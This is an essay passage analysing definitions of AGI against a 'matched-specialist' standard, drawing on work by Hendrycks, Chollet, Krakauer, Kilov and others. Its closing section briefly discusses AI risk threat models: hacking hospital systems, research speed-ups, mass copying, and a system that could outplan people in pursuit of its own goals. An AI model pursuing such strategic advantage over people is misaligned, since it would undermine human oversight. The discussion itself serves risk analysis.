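The wording can also change forecasts. The same paper cites expert surveys in which the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, while the date for an even chance of fully automating labour was 2116. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from how the surveys worded the question.

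Large sums of money may also depend on the definition of AGI. Keep the Future Human mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI without any comparison to a human, as AI that generates $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI.

People also tend to change the standard after a machine has met it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how chess served as a proxy for thinking until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and then mattered much less in debates about intelligence. A standard that specifies its experts and questions in advance is harder to change afterward.

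### Whether an AGI has to meet the bar

The case for treating the matched-specialist reading as a necessary condition for AGI runs as follows:

1. An AGI has the full breadth of human cognitive ability.
2. Human cognitive ability includes what specialists can do in their own fields.
3. If a specialist reliably does better than a system on some question, the system lacks part of that ability.
4. Therefore, a system that falls short of a specialist on any question is not an AGI.

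The argument depends on an ambiguity in "human cognitive ability". If the phrase means everything humanity can do, premise 2 is true, but nobody has the full breadth premise 1 requires. If it means what one person can do, premise 2 is false, because no person has every specialist's skills.

A definition of general intelligence that required expert knowledge in every field would exclude every human. This is a serious problem, since people are the standard example of general intelligence. A surgeon who knows no contract law is still generally intelligent, so general intelligence can't require a lawyer's knowledge of contracts.

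A defender of the bar could reply that the surgeon might have become a lawyer instead. On this view, the system doesn't have to match every specialist today, but it must be able to reach a specialist's level in any field after suitable training. This requirement is much closer to what people can do, but it is still too strict for many of them, because some would never make good surgeons or mathematicians however long they trained.

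Another reply is based on what the machine is for. A surgeon's ignorance of contracts does little harm, because people take their contracts to a lawyer. But if a company offers one system to replace both the surgeon and the lawyer, users will ask it about both surgery and contracts, so it should match the surgeon on surgery and the lawyer on contracts, or send the user to someone who can. This is a good reason to hold such a product to the matched-specialist bar, but it doesn't support premise 1 or 2, because a system can be unfit to replace a lawyer for the same reason that a surgeon is.

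AI may not need to match human experts even to replace them. AI Impacts imagines AI that takes over all hairdressing because it is so cheap, even though its haircuts are slightly worse. Customers might accept slightly worse work from a hairdresser but not from a surgeon. AI must therefore match specialists to replace them without any loss of quality, but not to have the kind of general intelligence that individual people have.

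### Why the first system to pass would be far above the bar

Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, pointed out in a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that if "human-level" means at least as good as a human at every mental skill, the first machine to qualify will in practice be much better than humans at many of them.

Suppose an AI system writes software, drafts contracts and plans experiments, and we compare how much specialist-quality work it completes in a day with the output of a human specialist in each skill. At first it produces four times as much as the specialist in software, the same amount in contracts and one-eighth as much in experiments, and all three outputs double every year. After three years it matches the specialist in experiments, and by then it produces 32 times as much software and eight times as many contracts.

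The system meets the bar only when its weakest skill does. Software developers would feel the system's effects long before then. AI Impacts warns that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any system technically qualifies.

AI Impacts finds it hard to usefully define an alternative bar, under which a system is human-level if it is competitive with a human overall, with strengths that make up for its weaknesses. For example, a company may pay more for a microscope than for a worker, but that doesn't make the microscope intelligent.

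Grace's point is compatible with AI taking a long time to get from an ordinary person's level to an expert's. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Grace (2015) asked how long AI would take to get from an ordinary person's level to Einstein's. She found that a common argument from brain size, which concludes that it would take almost no time, did not work in a straightforward way. Chess programs took about 15 years to go from strong amateur level to reliably beating the best players, which suggests that the interval can be long.

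### An ordinary adult as the standard

If such an interval is likely, it matters whether a definition of AGI refers to an ordinary adult or a specialist. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a well-educated adult as its standard and explicitly rejects the combined knowledge and skills of all such adults. It also excludes the kind of specialized know-how that people sell.

Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from over a century of data on how test scores correlate. They derive ten abilities from it, each worth 10%, and a system must score 100% to count as AGI. GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, seven points out of ten for solving unfamiliar problems, and zero for storing new long-term memories.

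GPT-5 is an old model by now, but its score of zero shows how this definition can be stricter than the single-expert criterion. A system that forgets every conversation could still match a pharmacologist on separate questions that each include all the relevant facts. It would fail the definition because it couldn't remember what happened last week, as an educated adult can.

Burnell and colleagues use a broader sample of adults, many of them less educated than Hendrycks's adult. Their framework also has ten parts, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). For each part, testers work out what percentage of the adults the system outperforms. A system below the median on any part has a significant weakness. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten can match at least half the sample.

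A system exactly at the median on all ten faculties does at least as well as half of adults on each one, but it may be a different half each time. It matches or beats an adult on all ten only if that adult is at or below the median on all ten. If the ten scores were independent, that would be true of one adult in 1,024. Human abilities tend to go together, however, and if the scores follow a bell curve and any two of them have a correlation of 0.5, the share is one in 11. The other ten adults out of 11 would each be better than the system at something. Even with ordinary adults as the standard, matching half of them on all ten abilities at once is therefore much harder than doing so on each ability separately.

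Burnell and colleagues also describe a system in the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, which could match almost anyone in the sample on each of them. Very few people, if any, would have such a profile.

### Expert performance as evidence

A system that met the matched-specialist bar could do something no human can, but it might not follow that it was generally intelligent. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks think that much less is enough. As Johnson reports, they argue that current language models already have general intelligence, and they sort the evidence into three tiers:

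- **Turing-test level.** The system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. In a separate study at the University of California San Diego, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
- **Expert level.** It wins gold medals at academic olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields, and is competent at creative and practical reasoning.
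- **Superhuman level.** It makes revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever do.

Chen and his colleagues judged that the leading models had reached the first two levels. Their expert level is far below the matched-specialist bar, since a model can solve PhD-level problems in several fields and still do worse than the specialists in each. They don't treat any level as proof of general intelligence. They argue that people infer one another's intelligence from behaviour alone, often on weaker evidence than language models have provided, and that it would be inconsistent to demand more of a machine.

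In a reply to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough look-up table could handle any task with typed inputs and outputs, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table could meet the single-expert bar by storing a specialist's answer to every question.

The table would be too large to exist. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts this but says it does not matter to his argument. The table proves that good answers do not logically guarantee intelligence, but it does not show that a machine anyone could build could match specialists on new questions without intelligence. Maudlin counts language models as real examples of unintelligent systems with mostly good output, but this assumes what he needs to prove.

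He has a better argument about evidence. When a person answers well, we have reason to think that the brain that produced the answer works much like our own, whereas we know that engineers built the machine to produce such answers. He compares this to shopping for fruit after learning that many people have been making convincing imitations, so that a quick look is no longer enough. This is a reason to test machines more thoroughly than people, though it doesn't establish how much testing would be enough.

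The philosopher Daniel Story noticed a shift in how Chen and his colleagues use their definition, which describes a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. When critics say that some of these tasks require a body, Chen and his colleagues call the demand for a body a human-centred bias, although their own definition refers to humans. The single-expert criterion has a similar gap, because a system could match a surgeon on every written question about surgery and be unable to operate.

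### Skill and the ability to acquire it

The AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence in 2019 as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarizes Chollet's objection that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data.

Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and learn to answer 90% of questions about existing drugs correctly, one from 1,000 examples and the other from a million. They do equally well against a pharmacologist, but Chollet would call the first much more intelligent. The difference might show when a new class of drugs appears and there are only 50 examples to learn from.

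Chen and his colleagues reject this view. They argue that a chess master who took ten years to learn the game is just as good as one who took a single year. That is correct about chess, and the single-expert criterion also treats the two players as equals. But someone choosing one of them to learn an unfamiliar game by next month would prefer the faster learner. The dispute is partly about whether "intelligence" should refer to what a system can do now or to how quickly it could learn something else.

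Chollet's objection is strongest against a fixed test, because developers can prepare for it. Taken literally, "any specific question" includes questions about a drug that went on sale yesterday, and a system that couldn't learn would soon fall behind the pharmacologist on those. Testers could invent a drug, give the system and the pharmacologist the same two-page description, and ask how it interacts with other drugs. A system that matched specialists on many such tests would have shown some ability to acquire skill, though perhaps not as efficiently as a human. Chollet's ARC puzzles are designed to isolate this ability, and models have done far better on the second set than on the newer third.

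Krakauer prefers a definition from psychology, where "general intelligence" refers to correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities someone has. In 1904 Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A single factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. Krakauer found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation in 19 language models' scores on five tests, so in this sense the models have general intelligence.

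Part of that figure reflects progress over time, since newer models tend to be better than older ones at everything. On a set of four tests, the share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason step by step arrived. The drop may mean that models are becoming more specialized, but the 64% figure comes from only four models, which is too few to establish this.

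The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. This claim and Krakauer's can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Krakauer compares models with one another, and a model that beats its rivals at mathematics usually beats them at programming too. The essay is about a single model, which may solve a hard problem and then fail an easier one that a person would find similar.

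A good score on a sample of questions is weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than in a person. A pharmacologist who passes an exam can probably answer many questions that were not on it, partly because she hasn't memorized thousands of books. The essay mentions a neural network that was highly accurate at recognizing cancer in photographs of skin. It relied partly on whether the picture included a ruler, because doctors had often photographed malignant growths next to one. Such a network could match a dermatologist on the test photographs and fail in a clinic that photographs every mole next to a ruler.

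*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that higher benchmark scores don't show that a system has general intelligence, because existing benchmarks don't cover everything general intelligence requires. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends the stronger claim that AGI is impossible. Even if both are right, a machine could still meet the single-expert criterion in a particular field, and a patient who got better advice about apixaban would still benefit.

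### Calculators and brittle experts

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) distinguishes capability from intelligence. Calculators have been better than people at arithmetic for decades, but a calculator can't adapt one of its rules to a new purpose or notice that two problems are alike. The paper describes intelligence as doing "more with less", or explaining many things with a few simple ideas. Its example is the inverse square law, by which an effect falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. Physicists have applied this law to gravity, electric charge, light and sound.

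They write that a gifted mathematician is not a vast collection of calculators, and is often rather bad at calculating. A language model might be such a collection, able to match specialists on an enormous number of questions by having a separate method for each kind. It would then have capability without intelligence. In 2025 they considered intelligence in their sense unproven in language models. To prove it, researchers would have to look inside a model for simplified concepts that it reuses across problems, as well as count its correct answers.

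In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) replies that most human experts would fail this standard too. He cites 1980 experiments by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, in which people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays that would damage healthy tissue at full strength. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Participants first read about a general who divides his army and sends the groups to a fortress along different roads. When they read the story as part of a memory task, only 3 of 15 people found the solution. In another experiment, everyone found it when the researchers told them to use the story as a hint.

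Kilov also collects evidence that expertise is brittle:

- Surgeons' years of practice did not predict how well they did on a surgical simulator.
- Neurologists did poorly at diagnosing heart cases.
- Radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture.
- Experienced accountants had more trouble than novices in applying a new tax law that replaced an old one.

He concludes that experts mostly rely on a large store of specific patterns. He argues that if we call that intelligence in people, we should also call it intelligence in an "archipelago of experts", an AI system made up of millions of specialized modules with no unifying principles.

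The evidence is good reason to think that a pharmacologist's skill doesn't consist mainly of deep general principles, and it supports treating a system that matches her as an expert on drugs. It is less convincing as evidence that the system has general intelligence. The telephone exchange is a group of separate experts, and although each of them is intelligent, the exchange itself doesn't seem to have general intelligence. It also has trouble with questions that span fields, such as whether a patient's contract obliges an insurer to pay for an unusual drug, because somebody has to combine what the lawyer and the pharmacologist know.

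The tumour experiment can also support the view that human intelligence is general. People rarely noticed the analogy without help, but they could use it as soon as somebody pointed it out. A collection of separate modules might not be able to use it even with that help. Kilov accepts that people sometimes transfer ideas between fields, though he thinks they usually need knowledge of the new field first.

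### Adaptability instead of generality

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue for abandoning generality as a goal. They argue that humans are specialists in what helped their ancestors survive. Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess because other people are so bad at it, and an ordinary computer can easily beat him. Nobody can navigate by echoes as a bat does. They say people think of themselves as general because they cannot see their own blind spots.

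Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In his view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems.

They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and learn useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns. They expect specialized systems to perform better, because a machine that has to both predict how proteins fold and do laundry will probably be worse at proteins than one that works only on proteins.

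One argument uses the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method is best on every possible problem. By this argument, no machine can be best at everything, but one could still match human specialists, who work on a small and unusual subset of possible problems. The single-expert criterion also doesn't require one model to do all the work, because a system could pass each question to whichever specialized model is best at it.

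Goldfeder and colleagues want to stop using human performance as the main benchmark. But their definition requires a system to exceed humans at any human task once it has adapted, so someone still has to measure how well humans do each one. In effect, they keep the comparison with specialists, replace "at least as well" with "better", and allow time for training. They don't limit that time or say what makes a task useful. Their proposal is most helpful as an addition to the single-expert criterion. Testers could check whether a system matches the pharmacologist today and also measure how long it takes to catch up with her when the subject changes.

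### Human-level performance and risk

An AI doesn't have to be better than everyone at everything to be dangerous. A system that could break into hospital computers more effectively than any human expert would be a threat even if it were bad at unrelated tasks, such as writing poetry. This is partly why *Taboo human-level intelligence* recommends avoiding the term "human-level AI", which people often use as if AI would become dangerous when it could do everything a human can.

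An AI system's lack of a skill is reassuring only if causing the harm requires that skill, and a machine may not need every skill that a person would. Early chess computers that beat grandmasters probably had a poorer feel for a position than their opponents, but they made up for it by calculating many more moves. An AI system with poor scientific intuition might similarly compensate by trying thousands of experiments.

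AI research shows how much can change before a system meets the bar. Suppose AI does a share p of the work almost instantly, and people do the rest at their old pace. Research then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − p).

If AI can do half the work, research goes twice as fast. If it can do 90%, research goes ten times as fast, even though the system falls short of human researchers on the remaining tenth. The speed-up can't exceed tenfold unless AI can help with that tenth too. This calculation optimistically assumes that people and AI can divide the work cleanly. Still, a tenfold speed-up would be an enormous change, and a system could produce it without meeting the single-expert bar.

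The bar can also understate what a system could do, because it compares the quality of one answer with that of one expert's answer. *Keep the Future Human* points out that developers can copy an AI system along with everything it has learned, and run it faster by adding computing power. Ten thousand copies of a system that only matches a typical researcher could do the work of a very large research institute.

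The threshold for moral consideration has even less to do with expert performance. Many people think that animals deserve moral consideration, even though animals can't pass tests of expert knowledge. Whether an AI system deserves it probably depends on whether the system can suffer, which such tests aren't designed to measure.

*Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes focusing on superhuman strategic ability. A system that can outplan people in pursuit of its goals is more directly dangerous than one that knows more than they do about kidney surgery. But strategic ability is harder to test, because good plans can fail through bad luck and few strategic questions have a reference answer.

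Terms such as "human-level AI" and AGI are also useful in practice, because politicians, journalists and forecasters need a short phrase, and most people understand these ones well enough to start a conversation. A list of separate thresholds for hacking, research, strategy and employment would be more accurate, but few people would remember it. This convenience justifies using the shorthand in a speech or a headline, but not in a safety test, where developers can name the ability that worries them. Google DeepMind does this with its threshold for automated AI research, which a model could reach even if it knew nothing about drugs such as apixaban.
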